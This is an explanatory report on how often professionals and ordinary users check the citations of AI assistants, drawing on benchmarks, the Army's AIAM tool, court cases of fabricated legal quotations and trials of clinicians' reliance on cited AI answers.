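Even strong models get many questions about engineering drawings wrong. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 377 questions about large drawings from mechanical engineering, architecture and transport. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 59% of the mechanical questions correctly and averaged 53% across the three fields. The questions required reasoning, and partly correct answers earned no credit, so models would probably do better at reading a label. The drawings came from textbooks, public repositories and design documents, and may differ from those in repair manuals. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

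When Li and colleagues classified a sample of the errors, they attributed 47% to failures to work out how parts or views relate to each other, and 12% to misreading a local detail. But image detail seems to have mattered more than one would expect from the 12% figure, because four models' average score rose from 36% to 49% when they received enlarged, overlapping sections along with the full drawing. Letting the models choose where to zoom in was less reliable, and lowered their average score on mechanical drawings from 44% to 36%.

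Kumar and colleagues tested models on a task closer to a mechanic's work. They showed 494 diagrams from military repair manuals to four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, and asked them to list the numbered parts. The models listed between 61% and 87% of the numbers. That may overstate how well they read the drawings, because parts are usually numbered consecutively and a model could guess numbers it hadn't read.

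The models' descriptions scored at most 0.18 out of 1 for matching the manuals' wording. Some of the mismatch was harmless, such as "self-locking nut" for "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE", and scores based on meaning were two to six times higher. The models also had to identify parts by appearance, because they saw the diagram without its parts list. An assistant has the same limitation when its search finds a drawing but not the accompanying text, as happened with the Cessna antenna.

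### The US Army's maintenance assistant

The US Army uses an assistant of this kind, called Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Maintenance (AIAM). According to *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance making strides in FY26* (Chmielewski, 2026), it went live in March 2026 and became available to other branches of the armed forces. It has five workflows: general questions, operation, maintenance, troubleshooting, and preventive checks. The preventive checks workflow lists inspection items in the order they are due and fills in an editable version of the Army's inspection form.

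If the tool can't solve a problem, it passes the case to an on-call expert, who sees the full history and tries to help remotely. If that fails, someone travels to the equipment. *CECOM ILSC AIAM team brings AI maintenance tool to Soldiers* (Chmielewski, 2026) also describes a planned feature that would let soldiers in combat skip the AI and go straight to an expert. These arrangements help when the soldier or the tool detects that an answer has failed, but a wrong answer that is stated confidently might never reach the expert.

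The same July 2026 article refers to "human-in-the-loop oversight that keeps the tool 100 percent accurate" but gives no test results to support this. The phrase comes in a sentence about adding new manuals, so the oversight may consist of people checking that each manual loaded correctly. Those checks would help, but they wouldn't ensure that the tool always finds the right procedure and describes it accurately.

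*Artificial Intelligence Assisted Maintenance tool undergoes successful unit testing* (Chmielewski and Murphy, 2025) describes a six-day Army trial with a support battalion. Soldiers used the tool on generators and command systems, and the developers added 22 features in response to their feedback. Murphy, one of the article's authors, develops the tool. The article reports "overwhelmingly positive feedback" from soldiers but no error rate, so the trial doesn't show how often the tool was right.

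None of the three articles mentions citations to manual pages. The features added during the trial include displaying images and sections of the operating instructions, so soldiers can see at least some original material. It is unclear whether they can trace each piece of advice to a page.

The tool has also exposed mistakes in the manuals. A language model ranks user-reported problems on the developers' dashboard, where errors and omissions in the manuals show up quickly. Chmielewski writes that some of these errors are decades old. If an answer repeats one of them, a soldier who checks the citation will find that the answer matches the manual. The mistake is more likely to be noticed when someone who knows the equipment questions the value, or when the repair fails.

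## Do users open the citations?

Users of general chatbots and search engines appear to open the source for only a small share of answers or citations. Nobody appears to have published this checking rate for the assistants that doctors, lawyers and mechanics use at work, so the evidence comes from small observational studies and from court cases in which a check failed.

### What people do when software records it

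In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The students judged the accuracy of answers to questions such as why leaves change colour in the fall. The researchers gave them no instructions about references. Software recorded when a student moved the mouse over a reference, which opens a preview in most of the assistants, and when they clicked on one.

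Hover and click rates were below 25% for every assistant. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students still rated their satisfaction with most assistants above 4 out of 5, and they often agreed with an answer without looking at its sources. They did so even with Qwen, whose references the researchers had rated the least accurate.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the 12% is a share of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if students clicked 12% of the references, they opened about one per answer, which is a reasonable spot check. If they clicked a reference in 12% of answers, they opened none in about seven of every eight answers.

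Twelve students are too few to give a reliable rate, and the assistants date from July 2025. Mouse tracking also misses students who read the name of a source without moving the mouse over it. The students probably checked more than they normally would because they were told to judge accuracy, but probably less than a professional would because being wrong had no consequences for them.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers far more people, using the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. The records include 12,593 Google searches that produced an AI summary. Users clicked a link in the summary in only 1% of visits to results pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

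The 1% figure may be somewhat low because Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, and most summaries cited at least three sources. Pew also collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, so some links may have differed from those users saw. The summaries may not be the only cause of the gap between 8% and 15%, because Google shows them more often for long searches and for questions.

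Ordinary search is a weak proxy for professional work. Many searches are for facts that matter little, and Google shows the summary whether or not the user wants one. A mechanic who asks for a torque value, by contrast, is about to act on it, may have to answer for the result and can follow the link to an authoritative manual. People using search also often open a page to read more about a subject rather than to check a claim. Pew's data show that people can ignore a link in front of them, but they don't show that doctors open 1% of their citations.

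People check much more when they have a reason to, but they may not use the citation to do it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne asked 199 people six factual questions and paid a small bonus for accuracy. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, with links to web pages. Participants could also press a button to search Google for the question, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

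Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one non-AI page for every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited were from links supplied by the chatbot. When people checked, they nearly always searched for themselves. People using an ordinary product might behave differently, because the search button made searching easy and participants knew that the extension was recording them.

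Whether someone checked depended mostly on the person. Those who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to open other pages, and people also checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. They were not measurably more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. This limits how much checking can protect users, because people who check 40% of answers would check only about 40% of the wrong ones.

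Yazan and colleagues describe trust as an attitude participants already had, but they measured it after the task. Some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found mistakes.

### What people say they do

People report clicking more often than Pew recorded. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a UK survey that the polling company Ipsos conducted for the Association of Online Publishers, whose members lose visitors when readers stay with the AI answer. In the survey, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one link to a media site in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chat-style search.

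The 34% and Pew's 1% partly measure different things. Ipsos asked what people would do with a response, while Pew counted every visit, including the trivial ones. Someone who sees 50 summaries a month and opens a source only for the one that matters can honestly say they click on links, but their click rate would be 2%. People may also overestimate how careful they are, since saying they would click takes no effort. The studies also differ in country and date, and Ipsos asked only about media links, so the gap doesn't show how much people exaggerate.

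Surveys of professionals have mostly asked about attitudes. Sermo's *How OpenEvidence AI is transforming clinical decision-making* describes a poll in which 44% of doctors named accuracy and misinformation as their concern about such tools. Sermo, which runs an online community for doctors, did not report how often doctors open the sources. One GP who often uses OpenEvidence wrote that they verify information "if I am suspicious". This works only if wrong answers look suspicious, but in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people checked wrong answers no more often than right ones.

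### How researchers and clinicians check

Academic researchers are a useful comparison for doctors and lawyers because checking sources is part of their job. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 11 PhD students and five postdoctoral researchers use AI assistants for their own work. Each spent about half an hour thinking aloud while doing a task they had already planned, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. The team didn't reveal its interest in verification until afterwards, to avoid prompting more checking.

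The participants checked selectively. Those looking for new literature were generally careful, following links or searching for the papers elsewhere. Those summarising a paper they already knew checked the points that seemed wrong. But participants often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, even though they were less able to notice mistakes in them.

Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for something like a thesis or a paper. That saves effort on ideas they later abandon, but the sessions were too short to show whether they checked later. A mechanic or an emergency doctor may have no later chance to check.

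Participants didn't always check an answer, even when they noticed a mistake in it. Six pointed out inaccuracies and carried on. One saw that the assistant had written "GPT-4" where the paper discussed GPT-4V, a different model, and decided that this didn't matter for the task. The same person did check where the paper's data came from, because the task depended on it.

Some participants opened a source but had trouble finding the cited material in it. One searched a paper for "mind perception theory", a phrase from the assistant's answer, and found nothing. The paper used the words "mind perception", which the participant found only by shortening the search. Others failed to find a passage because the assistant had reworded it. One participant asked the assistant three times for better sources and received references that didn't exist.

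A smaller study suggests that clinicians may stop before they reach the sources. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 12 clinicians as they worked through complex written cases with AI tools. The clinicians gave the model plenty of detail about the patient but used the model mainly to look things up. They scanned the output, picked out one cue that confirmed what they were thinking and moved on.

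Looking for agreement is a poor way to find errors, because a reader can easily pass over a wrong sentence. Rahdari and colleagues studied how clinicians work with AI and didn't measure how often the clinicians opened sources. The cases were written exercises, and 11 of the 12 clinicians were 35 or younger. With a real patient, clinicians would have more reason to check but probably less time.

### The missing logs

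Companies and hospitals could directly measure how often users check citations, since software can record each time a user opens a source. Duke University's health system came close to publishing such data. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, an assistant that answers questions about a patient's record. Every claim has a citation that opens an "evidence card" with the note or test result behind the claim.

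Over 11 months, 2,635 users gave Scout 80,465 tasks. The paper's main results cover how often people returned, what they asked for, how long they waited and what each task cost, but not how often they opened an evidence card. Scout's logs store each response with its citations. If they also record when users open a card, Duke could calculate how often one of the largest groups of clinicians studied so far checked the evidence.

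Click rates for citations do not appear to be public for OpenEvidence, for the Westlaw and Lexis assistants, or for the maintenance tools of United Rentals, Bobcat and the US Army. Even if they were, they would be an imperfect measure of how often users check answers. A doctor might open a source out of curiosity, or might ignore the link and check the dose in a reference work they already trust, and the click log would not record that check.

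### A failed check in a federal appeal

Court filings provide some evidence of what happens when professionals don't check properly. A well-documented example is *United States v. Farris*, decided by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on 3 April 2026. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case, and the trial judge applied a sentencing rule that increases the penalty for people who lead others in a crime. Farris's court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed the increase.

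Howe told the court that a member of his staff had uploaded case documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, to create a first draft of the brief. He then worked in the same file for six hours, adding to what the software had written. He prepared the reply brief the same way.

The judges first became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found that three of its quotations didn't appear in the sources it cited, although all three sources were real. They found no similar wording in any other relevant authority, which made a mix-up between sources unlikely. The brief also misrepresented both cases it quoted.

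| Source | What the brief claimed | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines | It states that mere presence or knowledge doesn't make someone a participant | The quotation isn't there |
| *United States v. Washington* | The court reversed an increase on similar facts | The court *upheld* the increase, and the quotation isn't there |
| *United States v. Anthony* | The court removed an increase because the defendant hadn't directed anyone | The court removed it over a question of counting. The defendant had admitted directing others, and the quotation isn't there |

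The court ordered Howe to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain any discrepancies. He admitted that he hadn't adequately reviewed the draft. He said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel, had never used it this way for an appeal, and had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career. The court removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal.

Howe spent the six hours adding to the draft, evidently without comparing it with the sources. That was enough time to look up three quotations, so lack of time is at best a partial explanation. Reading *Washington* would have exposed both the false quotation and the reversed outcome. The free citation lookup from the non-profit Free Law Project would have exposed neither, because it checks only that a case exists (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

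The opinion doesn't mention whether CoCounsel's draft contained links or whether Howe opened any. The case therefore shows a failure to verify real sources, but not necessarily that a lawyer ignored a link.

### What the counts of court cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of such cases. It had 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

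A much smaller British collection shows a similar pattern. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally places 64 of its 100 entries in a category made up mainly of people representing themselves, and 18 in one for lawyers and law firms. Some entries are only suspected or disputed AI errors, and Lee warns that the figures don't show which group makes mistakes more often.

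Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, examines the lawyers in 114 US cases that were in Charlotin's database in October 2025. About 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms may have fewer people to review a brief, but they make up most US law firms, so the figure doesn't show that their lawyers check less.

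Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18, Westlaw tools in six, Lexis tools in three and CoCounsel, which Pfefferkorn counted separately, in one. Lawyers have therefore filed errors after using specialist research tools as well as general chatbots. The counts don't show which tools are riskier, because they don't account for how many lawyers use each one.

None of these collections gives a checking rate, because successful checks leave no public record. A lawyer who opens a case, finds that a quotation is missing and deletes it files an ordinary brief. A false quotation that nobody notices leaves no record either. The number of recorded cases is roughly

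recorded cases = drafts with errors × share left uncorrected × share that a court notices and writes about

The database could gain the same number of cases whether lawyers check very carefully or not at all. Suppose AI tools put errors into 10,000 drafts, lawyers correct 90% of these, and courts notice half of the remaining 1,000. The database gains 500 cases. It also gains 500 if the tools put errors into only 1,000 drafts, lawyers correct none of them, and courts again notice half.

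A fall in the count is equally hard to interpret. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and had recorded 117 in the fourth when Robert interviewed him. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, there are fewer errors to catch, and lawyers may not be checking any more than before. The recent counts may also rise as he finds more cases.

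Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". That seems fair for errors that courts have noticed. But courts are more likely to miss a misdescribed case than an invented one, so misdescriptions are probably underrepresented.

### Why people skip the check

Users have to spend time checking a citation before they know whether the answer is wrong. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how likely the source is to reveal the error, and how much harm the error would do. Suppose an assistant gives a mechanic a wrong torque value 5% of the time, checking the manual reveals half of these errors, and each error would cost $2,000 in repairs. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $50, which easily justifies a few minutes' work. If each error would cost only $20, a check saves an average of 50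 cents, which isn't worth the time.

The researchers in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues made informal judgements of this kind. Such judgements can be wrong because people feel the effort of checking immediately but have to guess how often the assistant is wrong, and the harm from an error may fall on a patient or client instead of on them.

Poorly targeted citations take more work to check. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that medical citations often point to broad texts that clinicians short of time can't check efficiently. Long reference lists also add work, and an average OpenEvidence answer has roughly 33 citations. Checking takes back some of the time the assistant is meant to save. In a survey of 100 Scout users, respondents described saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient on reviewing records, and they would lose part of that if they opened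 every evidence card.

For lawyers, the pressure often comes from busy caseloads and too little support, especially in small practices, according to Pfefferkorn, who adds that many of the lawyers hadn't understood that AI tools could be inaccurate. Those lawyers would have had no reason to look for mistakes.

Fluent writing makes errors harder to suspect. Clinicians at Duke tested a model that drafted hospital discharge summaries and found that it sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and added them up incorrectly. Yeh and colleagues write that the output looked so plausible that only reviewers familiar with clinical documentation could spot the error. The clinicians caught it before any affected summary entered a patient's record, but a busy doctor might have missed it.

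References can be reassuring in themselves. One of the academics said of a set of references, "I like the look of that". Several participants also found sources whose titles seemed relevant but which didn't support the answer when they looked more closely. In the Ipsos survey, about a third of users felt no need to click when they completely trusted the source. If professionals react the same way, they could be less likely to open a citation when it is to a leading medical journal.

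Past accuracy has a similar effect. One academic, who had received false quotations from AI before, checked a quotation and found it in the paper, then accepted the next two without checking. But a short run of correct answers is weak evidence of reliability. An assistant that gets one answer in 20 wrong has about a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.95¹⁰), so most people who checked their first ten answers would find no mistakes. Many might then stop checking, which is one way people can develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

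The Ipsos survey fits this explanation. Around a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode about once a month ended their search there, compared with almost 40% of daily users. But people who are satisfied with AI answers may use them more often, so the survey can't show that habit causes the difference.

Confidence in their own knowledge can make users more or less likely to open a citation. Some of the academics opened a source because the answer conflicted with what they knew, while others accepted an answer because it mentioned authors and ideas they recognised. An experienced mechanic would probably question a torque value that was wrong by a factor of 20. But if the assistant gave the value for an earlier version of the same machine, the mechanic might recognise it from past work and so not open the manual.

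## Do citations help readers reject wrong answers?

Citations help readers reject some wrong answers, but readers still accept most of them. People tend to trust an answer more when it has citations, whether or not they look at the sources. In a study of dermatology physicians, those who thought a source supported a wrong answer often abandoned their own correct answer.

### Citations increase trust

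In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. Some people received relevant citations, which the software found by searching the web for pages that matched the answer. Others received random citations taken from the answers to other people's questions.

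Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

The researchers report that trust rose even when the citations were random. In their statistical model, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13, though the smaller increase could easily be chance. The design of the experiment also supports their claim. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and people saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (about 10%). For the rest, they couldn't tell whether the citation was relevant, so most of the increase in trust probably came from the bracketed number alone.

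People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. When someone had checked an answer's random citations, trust averaged 7.55, which was not measurably different from trust in answers with no citations. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar correlation. Participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying on the AI less, while those who used the AI's explanations reported relying on it more.

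After people checked a random citation and found it irrelevant, they rated the chatbot's next few answers about as highly as before.

More precise links increase clinicians' trust. In a 2026 oncology trial, Adams, Marx and colleagues split AI treatment recommendations into separate claims and linked each claim to the guideline it came from. Across 7,476 ratings by 356 clinicians, the share expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect was nearly one standard deviation, compared with a quarter to half of one for more traditional ways of making AI advice transparent. Like the urologists' ratings of UroBot, these figures measure what clinicians thought of the answers, and the increase in trust is good only if the answers deserved it.

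### Why more trust is not always better

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of every 100 recommendations are right, and that links raise trust equally for right and wrong ones. At the oncology trial's rates, adding links would lead clinicians to trust about 60 of the 90 right recommendations instead of 24, and about 7 of the 10 wrong ones instead of 3. The overall effect on patients would depend on how much harm the wrong treatments did. If links helped clinicians tell right recommendations from wrong ones, they would raise trust in the right ones and lower it in the wrong ones.

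*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation of an AI's answer is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. By this standard, a citation is unusually useful for a torque value, because a technician with the right manual can compare two numbers. A doctor who opens a guideline to check a diagnosis still has to judge whether the passage fits the patient.

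Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An overall trust score can't measure this because it mixes the two cases, so a study has to record separately how people respond to right answers and to wrong ones.

### A randomised test of sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 US adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants didn't know this. The researchers randomly varied whether an answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search the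 web.

| What Theta's answer included | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding sources cut agreement with it by ten percentage points. This is the best evidence that citations can help people reject errors, because participants were randomly assigned to see sources or not. When the answer had an explanation, as answers from professional assistants usually do, sources cut agreement by only six points.

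Explanations had the opposite effect, so a wrong answer with both an explanation and sources persuaded people about as often as one with neither. People were also more confident when Theta gave a wrong answer with both features, averaging 5.61 out of 7, compared with 4.92 with neither.

Participants opened at least one source in 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may not explain all of the 13-point difference.

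Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, which made Theta's wrong answers look plausible and harder to reject. But the sources made the task easier, because they were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. Citations that don't support the claim, which are common in practice, would presumably help less.

Some participants noticed errors without opening any sources. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally and weren't assigned at random, but the gap is larger than the effect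 of adding sources.

Citations also helped in a later study of chatbots that analyse data, *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026). Each citation led to the steps of the analysis behind a claim. Compared with no explanation, the citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate.

### CORA: physicians who had to judge every citation

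The most detailed evidence from professionals comes from a study of CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions from clinical guidelines and a textbook. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports how 46 physicians from 21 countries used it. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited. They had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's choice before keeping or changing their own.

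With CORA, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 did better with CORA, 8 did the same and 1 did worse.

The physicians judged that 60.6% of the individual citations supported CORA's answer (citation precision). Supportive citations were a useful sign of accuracy, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found at least one, and on 65.8% of the others.

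To see how physicians used the advice, Chanda and colleagues applied two measures from earlier research:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to CORA's right answer ÷ cases where the physician was wrong and CORA was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong

Ideally, AI reliance and self-reliance would both be 100%. A physician who always copied CORA would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. The physicians scored 64.3% (110 of 171) on AI reliance and 64.6% (31 of 48) on self-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes this as one of three main approaches and notes that little research has examined how valid they are across fields.

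The averages don't show the large difference between cases in which the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer and cases in which none seemed to.

| Starting point | What the physician did | A citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

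When CORA was wrong and its citations looked weak, physicians who had first answered correctly almost always kept their answer. When a citation looked supportive, they abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can make a wrong answer look well founded, even though it lacks the evidence needed to settle the question.

Poor citations were also harmful when CORA was right. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer still had a wrong answer in 33 of the 50 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA's. An unsuitable source can therefore lead a careful reader to reject good advice.

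The published counts also imply that, in the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, physicians' accuracy fell from 52% (48 correct) before they saw CORA's choice to 34% (31 correct) afterwards. The citations may have helped some physicians keep a correct answer, but they didn't help anyone correct a wrong one. In all 44 decisions where the physician also started out wrong, the final answer was still wrong.

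By the same calculation, CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions. If physicians had copied it every time, they would have scored higher than the 82.6% they achieved by reading and judging the citations, but they would also have accepted all its errors. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could conclude that doctors should stop checking, even though checking was patients' only protection when CORA was wrong.

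### How far the CORA result can be trusted

Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers had supportive citations, so the study can't show that apparent support caused physicians to give up right answers. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's choice. Those who were confident in their own answers may have read the passages more critically and found less support in them, so confidence could explain both the rating and the final decision.

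No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether the citations made physicians better or worse at resisting wrong advice. There was also no group that answered a second time without seeing CORA's answers, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

The finding about wrong advice is based on only 48 decisions. The gap between 35% and 92% is too large to be explained by chance alone, but the true figures could be quite different from these estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the 35% figure, which is for supportive citations, runs from 17% to 53%.

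The study shows what can happen after doctors check citations, but not how often they check, because the physicians had to judge every citation. Conditions were fairly helpful, since the software highlighted the relevant sentences and the researchers used only questions for which CORA had rated its search results sufficient. But the physicians couldn't see the name of the guideline or textbook, weren't supposed to look anything up elsewhere, and had less than two minutes per question if they kept to the planned 20 to 30 minutes. A doctor with a real patient might investigate further.

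Chanda and colleagues also assume that no source could truly support a wrong answer. That is reasonable for exam questions with a settled answer and up-to-date sources, but not when a guideline is out of date.

### Automation bias without citations

Doctors also follow wrong AI advice when it has no citations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as their usual reference works. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

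Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, although only three had flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the share of correct first choices on the flawed cases was about 29 percentage points lower for the group given the flawed set.

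The physicians could choose whether to use ChatGPT, and about 70% in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors. The trial therefore shows that training and free choice didn't prevent automation bias. It can't show whether citations would have reduced or worsened it.

Chanda and colleagues argue that the physicians who used CORA did not show simple automation bias, which would have produced a self-reliance score close to zero. The physicians kept their right answers about two-thirds of the time, so they were not accepting everything. But their self-reliance score was only 35% when a citation seemed supportive. They had already rated every passage, so a rule telling doctors to open every source would not have prevented their mistakes.

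### The arithmetic of partial checking

A simple formula shows how many errors get past users who check only some of the answers:

uncaught errors = *e*(1 − *vd*)

Here *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *v* is the share of answers that users check, and *d* is the chance that a check catches an error. Multiplying the result by the number of answers gives the number of errors that users don't catch.

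If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, users who check 12% of answers and catch 65% of the errors in those they check will catch about 4 errors (50 × 0.12 × 0.65) and miss about 46. If they checked every answer, they would catch about 32 and miss about 18.

These inputs are illustrative. The error rate is hypothetical, 12% is the click rate for ChatGPT in a small study of students, and 65% is the CORA physicians' self-reliance score. No study has measured all three for one product and one group of users.

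The 65% is probably too high for many users, because it covers only physicians who had the right answer before they saw CORA's. A technician who asks for a torque value usually doesn't have one in mind. Across all of CORA's wrong answers, physicians finished with the right answer 34% of the time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a source for a wrong answer finished with the right one 37% of the time. About 35% may therefore be more realistic for people who don't already know the answer. The table shows how many of the 50 errors users would catch.

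| Answers checked | Errors caught if *d* = 65% | Errors caught if *d* = 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 16.3 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 32.5 | 17.5 |

Even 35% may overstate how much checking helps, since some people get the right answer without opening a source, as 24% did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But both studies counted a check as successful only if the person ended up with the right answer. A mechanic who noticed that the cited page didn't match could stop work and ask someone, which would also prevent the harm. Looking up a number in a table is also easier than judging a passage about a skin disease, so *d* could be well above 65% when the link opens the right manual.

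If users checked 12% of answers, they would catch only 6 of the 50 errors, even if opening a link always exposed the mistake. If the assistant's error rate fell from 5% to 2.5% and users checked as often as before, about 23 errors would get through. To keep the number that low at the original error rate, with *d* at 65%, users would have to check about 83% of answers.

If developers fix the obvious failures first, such as missing sources, a larger share of the remaining errors will have convincing citations. The CORA results suggest that such citations can mislead even a specialist, so the average value of *d* could fall even as the assistant improves.

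### Checking the right answers

The formula assumes that users are equally likely to check right and wrong answers. If they could sense which answers were wrong, they would catch many more errors with the same effort. If users check 120 of 1,000 answers (12%) without regard to accuracy, about 6 of the checks will fall on the 50 wrong answers, and users will catch about 4 errors (with *d* at 65%). If 25 of the checks fell on wrong answers, they would catch about 16.

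There is little sign that citations help ordinary users reject wrong answers. Kim and colleagues' participants opened the sources for 27.9% of wrong answers and 28.2% of right ones when there was no explanation, and for 22.1% and 25.0% when there was one. Yazan and colleagues also found that people were not measurably more likely to check when their chatbot was wrong. Both studies used general questions, so an experienced doctor or mechanic might do better in their own field.

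Users can more easily judge how much harm an error would do. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers concern brakes or steering, and 5 of those are wrong. A workshop that spreads its 120 checks evenly would catch 0.4 of these dangerous errors on average. If it used 100 of the checks on the brake and steering answers, it would catch about 3, and the total number of errors caught would hardly change.

This works only if people recognise which answers matter, and the invented procedure for the Cessna antenna would probably have looked routine.

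### When errors become rare

The formula also treats the checking rate as independent of the error rate. However, *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises decades of research showing that people who monitor automated systems tend to check less as the failure rate drops. People watching for a rare signal also get worse at detecting it as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer.

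People can miss rare problems even when they look at every item. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), workers who checked items for a target missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. In one study, individual workers missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items contained one. Combining several workers' judgements usually reduced mistakes, but it did not reduce missed targets in that condition, because most workers made the same error. A second reader may therefore add less protection than a clinic or law firm expects if both readers assume that the answer is probably right.

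Ding and colleagues found no decline in checking over the ten questions each person asked. But the median session lasted 17 minutes, which is too short to show whether people check less after months of use.

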